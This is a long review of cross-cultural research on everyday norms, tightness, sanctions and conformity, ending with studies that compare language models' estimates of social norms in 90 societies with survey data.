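The gap between Sweden and Ethiopia is widest for vulgar acts. It is about half as wide for moderately inconsiderate acts, because Swedes' greater concern for other people offsets part of their general tolerance. Swedes disapprove more than Ethiopians only in the last row, and only slightly. Permissive societies are therefore usually still more lenient than strict ones about inconsiderate acts, but by a smaller margin than for other acts.

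Differences between societies can reverse from one act to another. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in a park. Both acts are noisy, but someone who talks through a film spoils it for people who can't easily move away. It would be misleading to call one of these societies tighter than another without saying which kind of act is meant. Minkov and colleagues similarly argue that a society can be tight in one domain and loose in another, although the domains here are types of concern rather than areas of life such as family or work.

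Eriksson and colleagues suggest that societies with individualistic morality can be seen as looser. That is reasonable if looseness means rating everyday behavior leniently, but it doesn't fit how people describe their own country. In the same survey, perceived tightness was almost unrelated to how strictly people rated everyday behavior.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Individualistic morality accounts for 57 percent of the variation among the 71 societies in how permissive they are overall. It accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in individual ratings, because people in the same society disagree a good deal and ratings depend heavily on the scenario. The score is therefore useful for comparing countries but of little use for predicting how one person will judge a particular act.

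Galton's problem, which weakens many of the comparisons in the 2011 study, is less serious here. The main results held when the researchers accounted for similarities between neighboring societies and between those with related languages. They also held after adjusting for national income and for participants' education, social status and urban or rural background. Participants had to choose between two wrongs in the dilemmas, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements can't easily explain the results.

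The evidence that individualistic morality in particular is the cause is weaker. The society scores correlated at 0.90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at −0.83 with the strength of religious belief. Correlations this strong make it hard to separate a preference for care and liberty over loyalty and purity from a society's general secularism and liberalism. The influence could also run the other way, with people coming to value liberty because they grew up among others who mind their own business. Some of the dilemmas also worked differently in different societies, and the researchers advise caution in comparing scores.

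The published confidence intervals for the weights on the concerns are very narrow because the analysis includes 547,170 ratings, but they understate the uncertainty. The analysis compares how 71 societies treat 15 behaviors, and more ratings of the same behaviors can't replace additional societies or behaviors. When the researchers let the weights vary more freely, the intervals became somewhat wider. A single behavior can also have a large influence. According to the 2026 paper, of the answers that named one of the three concerns, 55 percent called kissing vulgar, and 46 percent did so for flirting and for cursing, while no other behavior exceeded 20 percent. The results on vulgarity therefore largely reflect these three behaviors.

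Participants also rated how common each act was, and common acts tended to be more acceptable (a correlation of 0.84 across the 150 scenarios). When Eriksson and colleagues added commonness to the equation, the weight on lacking sense shrank from −0.07 to −0.01, while the other weights changed much less. People in individualistic societies therefore seem to disapprove of senseless acts because few people do them, rather than because the acts are pointless.

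People also have some idea of how much these concerns influence them. The researchers asked participants how relevant each concern was to their judgments and compared the answers with that concern's actual effect on ratings in their society. Across societies, the correlation was 0.84 for inconsiderateness but only 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lacking sense. Asking people about specific acts is therefore a better way to learn how much a society minds vulgar behavior than asking them whether vulgarity matters to them.

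### From singing on a bus to euthanasia

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to serious moral questions in *Same flavours, different taste buds* (2026). Their Moral Flavours Model explains norms by three factors: how much moral concern an act evokes overall, which kinds of concern it evokes (its "flavor"), and how sensitive a society is to each kind (the society's "taste").

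An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose two acts each evoke 10 units of concern. For the first, 80 percent of the concern is about vulgarity and 20 percent about harm to others, and for the second the percentages are reversed. People in society A give vulgarity a weight of 2 and harm a weight of 1, while people in society B do the opposite. Disapproval of the first act is then 10 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 18 in A and 12 in B. For the second act it is 12 in A and 18 in B. Neither society is stricter overall, but each would find the other too tolerant of one of the acts.

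Eriksson and colleagues report that the model predicts 88 percent of the variance in norms for the 150 everyday scenarios across 90 societies, and 76 percent for 19 contentious behaviors, such as euthanasia, across 42 societies. They found that the same tastes apply to both. If so, people's views on a few moral issues would help predict whether they object to everyday behaviors such as singing on a bus.

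The 88 percent needs some context, because most of the variation in everyday norms is between scenarios and not between societies. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across scenarios and 0.6 across societies within a scenario. Someone who assumed that every society shares the worldwide average would then already predict

1.2² / (1.2² + 0.6²) = 80 percent of the variance.

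A model that predicts 88 percent would account for 8 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or two-fifths of the differences between societies. About a fifth of those differences is chance error that no theory could predict, so the model would account for about half of the rest. This result depends heavily on the figure of 1.2, which is only a plausible guess. But any model that correctly predicts that people dislike shouting at funerals will score high on these data, even if it contains little information about culture.

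The result for contentious behaviors may be more impressive, because societies disagree much more about homosexuality or divorce than about talking in a restaurant. The best evidence for the theory is that the tastes carry over from one kind of norm to the other. A model with enough adjustable weights can fit almost any set of ratings, but weights that fit only by chance shouldn't also fit a different set of behaviors.

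### What changed in twenty years

The researchers could compare the new ratings with those from the 2011 study, which had been collected about twenty years earlier, for 120 scenarios in 26 societies. The table shows the average change for each behavior in the 22 societies of their main analysis.

| Behavior | Average change in points | Societies where the rating rose (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
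| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

People have become more tolerant of some everyday behaviors and less tolerant of others, which is a more accurate summary than the paper's title, that everyday norms have become more permissive. Average permissiveness did rise, but only by 0.03 points on a scale spanning 5 points, and two behaviors, crying and using headphones, account for the increase. The average change for the other ten was −0.04.

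The rating for headphones probably rose because portable music players and then smartphones made wearing them in public ordinary. The increase for crying is harder to explain, because there was no similar change in technology behind it. Its rating rose in all 22 societies, which suggests a widespread change in attitudes towards showing emotion, but the survey had no questions about that.

Eriksson and colleagues describe the pattern of change as highly consistent across societies, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha measures the reliability of an average of several series and, like the reliability of national tightness scores, it rises with the number being averaged. With 22 societies, an alpha of 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.42 between the changes in two societies. The societies therefore share a clear trend, but the changes in Japan, for example, would only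 roughly predict those in Mexico.

Some of the common trend could be due to differences between the surveys. Participants in the first survey rated every scenario, while those in the second rated a selection, and the samples and translations also changed. The analysis adjusted for age and gender but couldn't adjust for every difference. A change of method would most likely raise or lower all ratings together, so the overall increase of 0.03 points is the least trustworthy result. Such a change can't easily explain why people became more tolerant of crying and less tolerant of arguing. Two surveys are also too few to tell whether the changes were gradual or happened mostly in the last few years.

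The researchers had used modernization theory to predict how norms would change. The theory holds that economic development makes people value liberty and care more, and tradition and purity less. If societies were becoming more individualistic, their norms should become less like Ethiopia's today and more like Sweden's. People should become more permissive overall and less troubled by vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behavior.

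The prediction about inconsiderate behavior was correct. For each standard deviation by which a behavior was more inconsiderate than average, its rating fell by 0.15 points relative to other behaviors. This matches the comparison of American ratings from 1974 and 2023, in which the most disruptive behaviors also lost the most approval. The researchers expected a further decline in settings where a behavior is especially inconsiderate, but they found a slight increase. The increase became a decline when they excluded people who failed the attention checks, so it is best to draw no conclusion.

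Ratings of vulgar behaviors fell by 0.08 points per standard deviation, contrary to the prediction that they would rise. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may have come to see vulgarity as harmful because it can offend or upset others. A society that is becoming more considerate might then grow stricter about vulgar behavior in public, even if fewer people personally find it disgusting.

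This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and it doesn't fit all the vulgar behaviors equally well. They name flirting and cursing as acts that people now judge more strictly, yet the average rating of cursing rose slightly, and the rating of kissing hardly changed. The decline comes mainly from flirting, which people may have turned against for a more specific reason, such as greater awareness of sexual harassment at work. Comparing the change in each setting could help to test this, because concern about harassment should lower the rating of flirting more at work or in a job interview than at a party.

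It is also uncertain whether morality changed as the theory requires. The researchers created the nine dilemmas for the new survey, so there are no scores from 2000 for comparison. Participants in the first survey also didn't say whether they found the acts vulgar or inconsiderate, so the analysis applies today's concerns to ratings from twenty years ago. If people used to see flirting as harmless fun and now see it as an imposition, the concern itself has changed, not only the weight people give it.

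Other evidence does suggest that societies can change in parallel. *Global directions of change in moral norms* cites a study that found almost identical patterns of change on 27 moral issues in the United States and the United Kingdom over half a century. In both countries, acceptance rose quickly for homosexuality, rose more slowly for sex before marriage and fell for the death penalty. But the two countries share a language and much of their media, so they are more likely to change together than most of the 22 societies in the everyday-norms comparison.

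## Punishment of norm-breakers and conformity to norms

The 90-society survey covers what people find inappropriate. By definition, a tight society also tolerates little deviance, but neither the survey's ratings nor the six statements used to score tightness measure how people punish someone who breaks a norm.

### How researchers measure punishment

*Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies that each compared punishment in two or more societies. Some used games with real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In third-party games, an onlooker can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who divided money unfairly. Researchers ran both games in 15 very different populations and found at least some people in every population who were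 willing to punish unfairness.

Players in these games also punish in ways that do nothing for cooperation. People in 16 industrialized societies played a public goods game like the one in Roos and colleagues' simulation. Players spent similar amounts everywhere on fining those who contributed little, but societies differed widely in how much players fined those who contributed a lot.

An analysis of anthropologists' descriptions of 131 societies linked physical punishment to reliance on hunting, and reputational punishment to the absence of stored food. Case studies also describe a few societies where bystanders rarely or never punish anyone.

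Games show what people do when punishing costs them money, but few everyday norms involve anything like dividing money with a stranger. To compare ordinary behavior across many countries, researchers usually describe a norm violation and ask people what response would be appropriate. Molho and colleagues knew of only one cross-societal study linking tightness specifically to how people punish one another, and it used this method.

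### Ten violations in 57 countries

*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 22,863 people, about four-fifths of them students, who judged ten scenarios. One was an animation in which someone used up a resource that belonged to a group. Four others involved someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library or reading a newspaper at the movies. The other five described possible overreactions, such as a man attacking someone who had insulted his mother.

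Participants rated each act from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). They then rated four responses to it: making an angry remark, talking to someone else about the person, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing. The list did not include physical confrontation, so the researchers took ratings of it from two of the overreactions: the attack in response to the insult, and an animation of someone physically confronting the person who used up the shared resource.

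Norms about how to respond to a violation are called metanorms. To measure them, the researchers had to separate how harshly people respond from how bad they think the act is. A simplified version of their equation is

rating of a response = metanorm + b × (rating of the violation − worldwide average).

Without the last part, a country where people especially dislike singing in libraries would look more punitive than it is. The researchers did not make this adjustment for physical confrontation.

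The spread in the table is the standard deviation between countries, estimated from the published confidence intervals.

| Response | Average rating | Spread between countries | Correlation with tightness | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.69 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.41 to 0.09 |
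| Angry remark | 2.61 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.29 to 0.17 |
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.08 |

Countries differ most over physical confrontation, although this may be partly because its average comes from different scenarios. People rated an angry remark highest in 26 countries and doing nothing highest in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, they preferred gossip to the other sanctions, and in Thailand they preferred avoiding the person.

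People in tighter countries are more accepting of attacking or shunning a norm-breaker, and less accepting of doing nothing. But the differences are small. People in a country one standard deviation tighter than another would typically rate physical confrontation about 0.2 points higher and avoidance less than 0.1 points higher. Median income and gender equality predict acceptance of physical confrontation better than tightness does, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.72, so people in poorer and less gender-equal countries accept it more. Since these characteristics tend to occur together, a comparison of 57 countries can't show which of them matters.

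Tight countries are harsher in some ways but not in others. In countries where people accept physical confrontation more, they also tend to accept avoidance more (a correlation of 0.56) but gossip less (−0.72). Gossip is more acceptable in richer countries, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that it may partly replace harsher sanctions as living standards rise, but a survey taken at one time can't confirm this change. Correcting for response habits also lowers the correlations between sanctions, though probably not enough to explain a correlation of −0.72.

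The same correction casts some doubt on the link with tightness. The researchers subtracted each person's average appropriateness rating from both the ratings of punishment and the answers to the six statements. If two countries gave identical answers to the six statements and both rated physical confrontation at 1.5, but their overall averages were 2.0 and 2.6, the subtraction would put the first country 0.6 points higher on both tightness and acceptance of physical confrontation. The published figures don't show how much of the 0.50 arose this way.

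### From ratings to reactions

The less appropriate people think an act is, the more they tend to accept a sanction for it, and this held almost everywhere. Within a typical country, appropriateness ratings of the ten acts correlated at −0.77 with ratings of an angry remark, −0.67 with those of gossip and −0.39 with those of avoidance. A country's preferences among sanctions also seem to hold across different kinds of violation. Metanorms for gossip based only on the shared-resource scenario correlated at 0.92 with those based on five scenarios, but the five include that scenario, which raises the figure.

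The study also asked people how often they confront, avoid or talk about someone who does something inappropriate. People reported using a sanction more often in countries where it was considered more appropriate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 between reported use and the matching metanorms. However, Minkov and colleagues found little or no difference in reported reactions between tight and loose countries. The two findings are compatible because tightness explains only a quarter of the variation in acceptance of physical confrontation, and acceptance explains about a quarter of the variation in reported confrontation.

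*Reaction to norm transgressions and Islamization threat*, a smaller comparison, gives another reason for caution. Germans and Austrians described their culture as much tighter than Russians described theirs (4.33 and 3.50 on average), but the two groups did not detectably differ in how severe they considered various violations. Both groups judged other people's violations more severely than their own. With fewer than 150 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between the cultures.

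Punishment also varies within countries. *Tightening under threat*, which includes an analysis of 57 countries, reports that people from lower social classes are less tolerant of norm violations and more inclined to punish them. It explains this as an adaptation to constant economic insecurity. Surveys of university students may therefore underestimate how strictly many people in a country respond to them.

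### Climate messages in tight and loose countries

If norm-breakers face harsher treatment in tight societies, people there should be more careful to conform. The classic evidence on conformity across cultures comes from experiments modeled on those of the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judge the length of a line after hearing others give a wrong answer. *Which cultural dimensions predict variations in emotional conformity* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a 1996 review of these experiments found more conformity in collectivist cultures, though the review did not test tightness. The paper also cites evidence that people conform more in their emotions in individualist cultures, so the effect of culture on conformity may depend on what people are conforming to.

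In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea using data from a 63-country experiment on ways to encourage climate action, which randomly assigned participants to different messages. Tightness scores from the 57-country survey were available for 42 of the countries. The analysis covered 16,089 people in those countries, who either received one of three messages about norms or, in the control group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

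- The "dynamic norm" message described growing concern about climate change and growing numbers of people taking action.
- The "work together" message was a flyer saying that most people are trying to reduce their carbon footprint and inviting the reader to join in.
- The "pluralistic ignorance" message asked people to guess how many in their country consider climate change a global emergency, and then told them the survey result.

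Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100. They also chose whether to share a climate message on social media and could do up to eight pages of a tedious number task. Each page they completed paid for planting a tree.

The table shows how much larger each message's effect was in a tight country than in a loose one, based on the published estimates. Tight means one standard deviation above average tightness, like Singapore or India, and loose means one below it, like the Netherlands or Chile. A positive number supports the theory. The main analyses covered 41 countries and excluded Kenya, because its data lacked a question about politics.

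| Outcome | Dynamic norm | Work together | Pluralistic ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | −0.1 | +2.4 | −2.7 |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | −0.9 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| Sharing (percentage points) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Pages of the task (0 to 8) | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Three of the 12 differences were significant at the 5 percent level, and two of those went against the theory, since the pluralistic ignorance message worked better in loose countries for both belief and policy support. None remained significant after correcting for the 12 tests. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the tightness scores with Uz's index of how much people in a country differ from one another, so flaws in the six-statement scale can't easily explain them. Acierno and colleagues conclude that tight nations do not uniformly conform more to messages about norms, and that the effect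 probably depends on the message.

They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. For the dynamic norm message and belief, the data were 85 times as likely if tightness made no difference as under the alternative they specified. For sharing, the factors were only 3.0 to 3.4.

This weakness matters because the messages had their clearest effect on sharing. The dynamic norm message raised it by about 7 percentage points and the work-together message by about 5. None of the messages clearly increased belief, and the work-together message reduced how many pages people completed. Tightness has little to amplify when a message doesn't persuade people. On sharing, the confidence interval for the dynamic norm message is still compatible with an effect of about 4 points in loose countries and almost 10 in tight ones. The experiment is strong evidence against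 a large, general boost to conformity in tight countries, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one where messages work.

### Personal values in tight and loose countries

The evidence supports the theory better when researchers look at personal values. Smith (2017), in *Cultural Values Versus Cultural Norms as Predictors of Differences in Helping Behaviors*, extended the reasoning about strong and weak situations to whole countries. If tight cultures create strong situations more often, norms should guide behavior there, while personal values should matter more in loose cultures.

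In *When guiding principles do not guide*, Elster and Gelfand (2021) used World Values Survey data from 38,924 people in 24 nations to test whether values are less strongly linked to behavior in tight cultures. In loose cultures, people who cared more about the welfare of others and nature were more involved in civic life and did more for the environment, and people who valued tradition and security behaved more religiously. These links were almost nonexistent in tight cultures. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for individualism or national income.

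This supports the idea that personal values influence behavior less in tight cultures, but it doesn't show that norms guide behavior instead. Tight nations also tend to restrict civil liberties, so someone who cares about others may have fewer organizations to join. Values could also appear to matter less if people in tight nations differ less in their values, since a narrower range lowers the correlation between values and behavior.

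In *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values*, Elster and Ron (2025) ran two experiments that tried to activate either personal values or social norms, then measured environmental intentions and behavior. In loose contexts, only values changed what people intended to do. In tight contexts, norms also changed intentions, as the theory predicts, but the researchers had not expected values to still have an effect. Neither result extended to people's actual behavior.

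Elster and Ron seem to contradict both the climate experiment and the earlier finding about values. The studies may disagree about values because they compared different things. In a tight country, long-held values may not distinguish one person from another if everybody follows the same rule, but a reminder of those values could still change a person's intentions.

A simple model shows how people in tight countries could pay more attention to norms without responding more to messages about them. Let w be the weight people give to what they think others expect, and 1 − w the weight they give to their own values:

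intention = w × perceived norm + (1 − w) × personal values.

A message that changes the perceived norm by d points then changes the intention by w × d, where w is the weight of the perceived norm. In a loose country where w is 0.3 and people know little about the norm, a message might shift their perception by 10 points and their intention by 3. In a tight country, w might be 0.6, but people who already know the norm may shift their perception by only 5 points, so their intention also changes by 3. Values still matter less in the tight country, because their weight is 0.4 instead of 0.7.

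The climate data give this explanation only limited support. Acierno and colleagues mention forthcoming work suggesting that people in loose cultures are worse at judging others' willingness to act on climate change. But when they adjusted for how far each person's guess was from the survey result, the effect of tightness did not change.

Another possibility is that the messages described what others think or do without conveying that anyone would disapprove of the reader. People in tight countries may respond mainly to the prospect of disapproval, and anonymous participants could skip a page of numbers without being criticized. If so, tightness should have made the most difference to sharing, the one public outcome. The experiment found no clear difference there, although its estimate is imprecise.

 

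### Exchange students

Newcomers are the most likely to break norms by accident. Geeraert, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Tight Spot*, followed 889 exchange students, mostly aged about 17, who traveled between 23 countries. The students lived with host families and attended local high schools for eight to ten months. Two weeks and five months after arriving, they answered 20 questions about how easily they were adapting to, for example, local humor and public behavior, and how they felt about being there.

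Students adapted less well in tighter host countries and better if they came from tighter home countries. Each unit of host tightness went with a score 0.54 points lower on the seven-point scale (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.84), and each unit of home tightness went with a score 0.34 points higher (0.06 to 0.62). A unit is slightly more than the gap between Malaysia (1.19) and Hungary (0.25), the tightest and loosest countries in the study. The model predicts that a student will score about 0.5 points lower in Malaysia than in Hungary, but only 0.17 points lower in Japan than in the United States. Students' scores typically differed from the average by about 0.85 points, so most of the variation had other causes.

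The disadvantage of a tight host country was about the same after five months as after two weeks. Coming from a tight country did not detectably reduce it. The disadvantage was clear among students who were less agreeable or less honest and humble, but not among those who scored high on these traits. Conscientiousness helped students adapt in general, but did not reduce the disadvantage of a tight host country.

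Geeraert and colleagues suggest that people who grow up with strict norms learn to notice what others expect and to control themselves. Students from tighter countries were less likely to go home early, which supports this idea with evidence that doesn't rely on questionnaires. But they may also have stayed because giving up would have been more embarrassing in their home countries. The host country's tightness had no detectable effect on early returns, which were rare (4 percent).

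The evidence on host countries is weaker than the sample of 889 students suggests, because 341 of them went to the United States and only 129 went to the six tightest countries. The main analysis grouped answers by student but not by country, so it probably understates the uncertainty. A tight country may also be difficult for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar language. The researchers didn't measure whether hosts punished the students' mistakes, so the lower scores could come from the strain of following more rules rather than from punishment.

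### Predicting the consequences of one breach

How much would a traveler learn from knowing that one country has a higher tightness score than another? If the measures follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the share of country pairs in which the tighter country also accepts a sanction more is

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

Based on the correlations from the 57-country survey, the share of correct guesses is 67 percent for physical confrontation, 62 percent for avoidance, 48 percent for an angry remark and 45 percent for gossip. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. The tightness score therefore helps a little in guessing whether bystanders would condone physical confrontation or avoidance, but hardly at all for an angry remark or gossip.

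Even a perfect correlation would not show how likely people are to act, because the ratings measure only which responses people accept. Doing nothing had the highest average rating worldwide, so many minor breaches may pass without comment in tight countries too. The scenarios also leave out much that would matter to a real offender, such as whether people make allowances for a foreigner or for someone who apologizes.

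For a particular act, knowing how inappropriate local people find it is more useful than knowing the country's tightness score. Even tight countries have loose domains, so an AI assistant that relied on the national score could discourage a visitor from doing something that nobody minds. Where the state does the punishing, the law is a better guide than the score. For example, a visitor to Singapore can look up the fine for littering.

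## What language models know about norms in different societies

A language model learns about norms from its training text, in which millions of people describe, praise and complain about what others do. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in that text, the more likely a model is to accept it.

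### Everyday norms in the United States

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues report that language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants did.

An earlier study by the same team, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on the 555 scenarios that American adults had rated from 0 to 9 in January 2023. The team asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, and compared the estimates with the real averages.

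| Model | Average error in points | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison in the last column favors the models because they had a different task. The participants gave their own opinion of each act, while the models estimated the average opinion. About 40 people rated each scenario, and the published standard errors imply that their ratings typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical person's own rating is about 1.6 points from the average, even if that person knows exactly what others think. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating is largely a report of a shared norm, but they suggest that future studies give people and models the same task.

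The errors in the middle column don't depend on this comparison, and they are small for a scale from 0 to 9. The estimates also accounted for 82 to 91 percent of the variation in the average ratings, depending on the model.

Some individual errors were large. Americans rated reading in church at about 6.4, presumably because they pictured hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 underestimated the rating by 3.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.1. All four models overestimated the rating for kissing at the movies and underestimated the one for mumbling there. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the most considerate way to talk during a movie. The models' errors correlated with one another at 0.29 to 0.60, so agreement between two models is less reassuring than agreement between two independent sources.

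### Earlier comparisons between countries

The first studies to compare language models across countries mostly covered broad values and contested moral issues. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Tao and colleagues (2024) named a country in the prompt and compared the answers with nationally representative data on values. NormAd (2025) came closer to everyday life by testing whether models could judge what is acceptable in etiquette situations from 75 countries. Both studies found that performance varied by culture and that naming a country did not ensure accurate answers.

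*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral judgments with surveys on issues such as divorce and drinking alcohol. Correlations were near zero or negative for many older or smaller models, but considerably higher for GPT-4o and some other instruction-tuned models. *A bottom-up framework for cross-cultural evaluation of GPT-4o's social norm biases* (Liu, 2025) asked GPT-4o for the norms that stories from different cultures call to mind. The norms it produced were less specific to the culture, though not necessarily wrong.

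As with the Moral Flavours Model, a correlation across countries and topics together can be high even if a language model gives the same answers for every country. A test of cultural knowledge has to measure separately how well a model distinguishes acts and how well it distinguishes societies.

### The same 150 scenarios in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues made this separation in 2026, using the 150 scenarios from the everyday-norms survey. They asked each model to imagine that a number of people from a named society had rated a scenario on the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and to give the average rating with up to two decimals and no comments. They repeated this five times for each of the 13,468 combinations of society and scenario, for a total of 67,340 queries per model, and averaged the five answers for each combination.

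The researchers first looked for patterns in GPT-5's answers. They turned two of these into predictions that models make societies look too alike and that they distinguish societies better for acts people consider vulgar. They registered both predictions publicly in April 2026, before querying GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both held for all three models. The other results are exploratory.

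Because of a software fault, the researchers had only about 16 percent of GPT-5's ratings when they formed their predictions. The complete data changed GPT-5's figures somewhat, but the fault doesn't affect the test of the predictions, which used only the other three models.

### Measuring the size and the pattern of differences

Compression shows whether a model gets the size of the differences between societies right. For one scenario,

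compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages across societies.

Cross-cultural accuracy is the correlation across societies between a model's estimates for a scenario and the survey averages. It shows how well the model identifies which societies are stricter about that scenario. The figures below, for eating on a bus, are invented, as are the two models.

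| | Survey | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Society B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Society C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Compression | | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cross-cultural accuracy | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Model X puts the societies in the right order but halves the gaps between them. Model Y spreads them out as much as the survey does but makes B the strictest society instead of A. Eriksson and colleagues calculated both measures for each of the 150 scenarios, then averaged them.

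They also compared estimates with ratings across the scenarios of a single society. Suppose people in one society and a model rate eating in three places:

| | Survey | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Bus | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Funeral | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

The model's error is the average size of the differences, 0.5 points. The level offset is the average of the differences with their signs kept, −0.5, and a negative offset means the estimates are too strict. Subtracting the offset leaves differences of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the error without the offset is 0.33. The correlation within this society is 1, although two of the three estimates are wrong, because correlation ignores differences in level and spread.

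### Strict estimates that differ too little

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Cross-cultural accuracy | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Cross-cultural accuracy, corrected for noise | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Correlation within societies | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Error within societies (points) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
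| Level offset (points) | −0.32 | −0.64 | −0.19 | −0.44 |

All four models distinguish acts and settings well, as the correlations within societies show, but they are much worse at distinguishing societies. By the formula used earlier for tightness scores and sanctions, a cross-cultural accuracy of 0.23 to 0.33 means a model puts two randomly chosen societies in the right order about 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

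Chance error in the survey explains little of this. With that error, even a perfect model would have an average correlation of only about 0.90. After correcting for chance error and for inconsistency in the models' repeated answers, Eriksson and colleagues find correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. Chance error also makes the surveyed societies look slightly more different than they are, but correcting for that raises compression only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

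The models also rated acts as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. An assistant that relied on these estimates would tend to discourage people from doing things that others wouldn't mind.

Which model does best depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 has the smallest average error but the lowest cross-cultural accuracy, because its estimates are at about the right level everywhere while it ranks the societies poorly.

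The survey averages for a scenario have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across societies. If they follow a bell curve, someone who guessed the scenario's worldwide average for every country would be wrong by about 0.5 points, less than any of the models. The models didn't have those worldwide averages, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that much of their error comes from misjudging an act everywhere rather than in a particular country.

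Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the comparison with individual people. On average across societies, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the local norm than 82 percent of respondents' own ratings. For the other three models, the figure was 46 to 58 percent. Results for individual societies ranged from 2 percent for GPT-5.4 in one to 99 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in another. In the American study, the figure was 98 percent or more, but that study used different scenarios and mostly different models.

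### Where the compression might come from

A model could make societies look alike because it has little information about them, or because the prompt fails to bring out the information it has. Eriksson and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations. Some of this similarity is also sensible, because a forecaster who knows little about a country does well to stay close to the average. Spreading the estimates out proportionally would not change the order of the societies.

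The models understate the difference between countries, even though they exaggerate the difference between situations such as a funeral and a party. Within a society, they spread their estimates across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers cannot explain why they understate the difference between countries.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may make its answers less varied when it simulates people. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer World Values Survey questions as individual people from 12 countries, based on short descriptions of those people. The spread of an untuned Llama model's answers was 1.22 times that of real people's answers. After the model was trained on examples of instructions and good responses, the ratio fell to 0.59, while the share of correct answers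 rose by less than one percentage point.

Further training on survey answers made a related model better at guessing individual answers but again reduced the spread of its answers. Both can happen at once because always choosing a country's most common answer is often correct but produces no variety. The model kept 70 to 87 percent of the human spread for Western countries but only 11 percent for Nigeria.

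Ziaei measured differences among people in the same country, so the result doesn't directly explain why models make countries look alike. But it matters for judging the strength of norms, which is partly a matter of how much people agree. If the simulated Nigerians nearly all give the same answer, Nigerian norms will look more unanimous than they are.

### Kissing is easier than talking

Cross-cultural accuracy varies widely between behaviors. The table shows some of these differences for GPT-5, and the order of the behaviors is similar for the other models. The last column gives the vulgarity marker, which is the percentage of "vulgar" answers among those that named one of the survey's three concerns.

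| Behavior | Cross-cultural accuracy, GPT-5 | Vulgarity marker |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Cursing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Laughing out loud | 0.28 | 16% |
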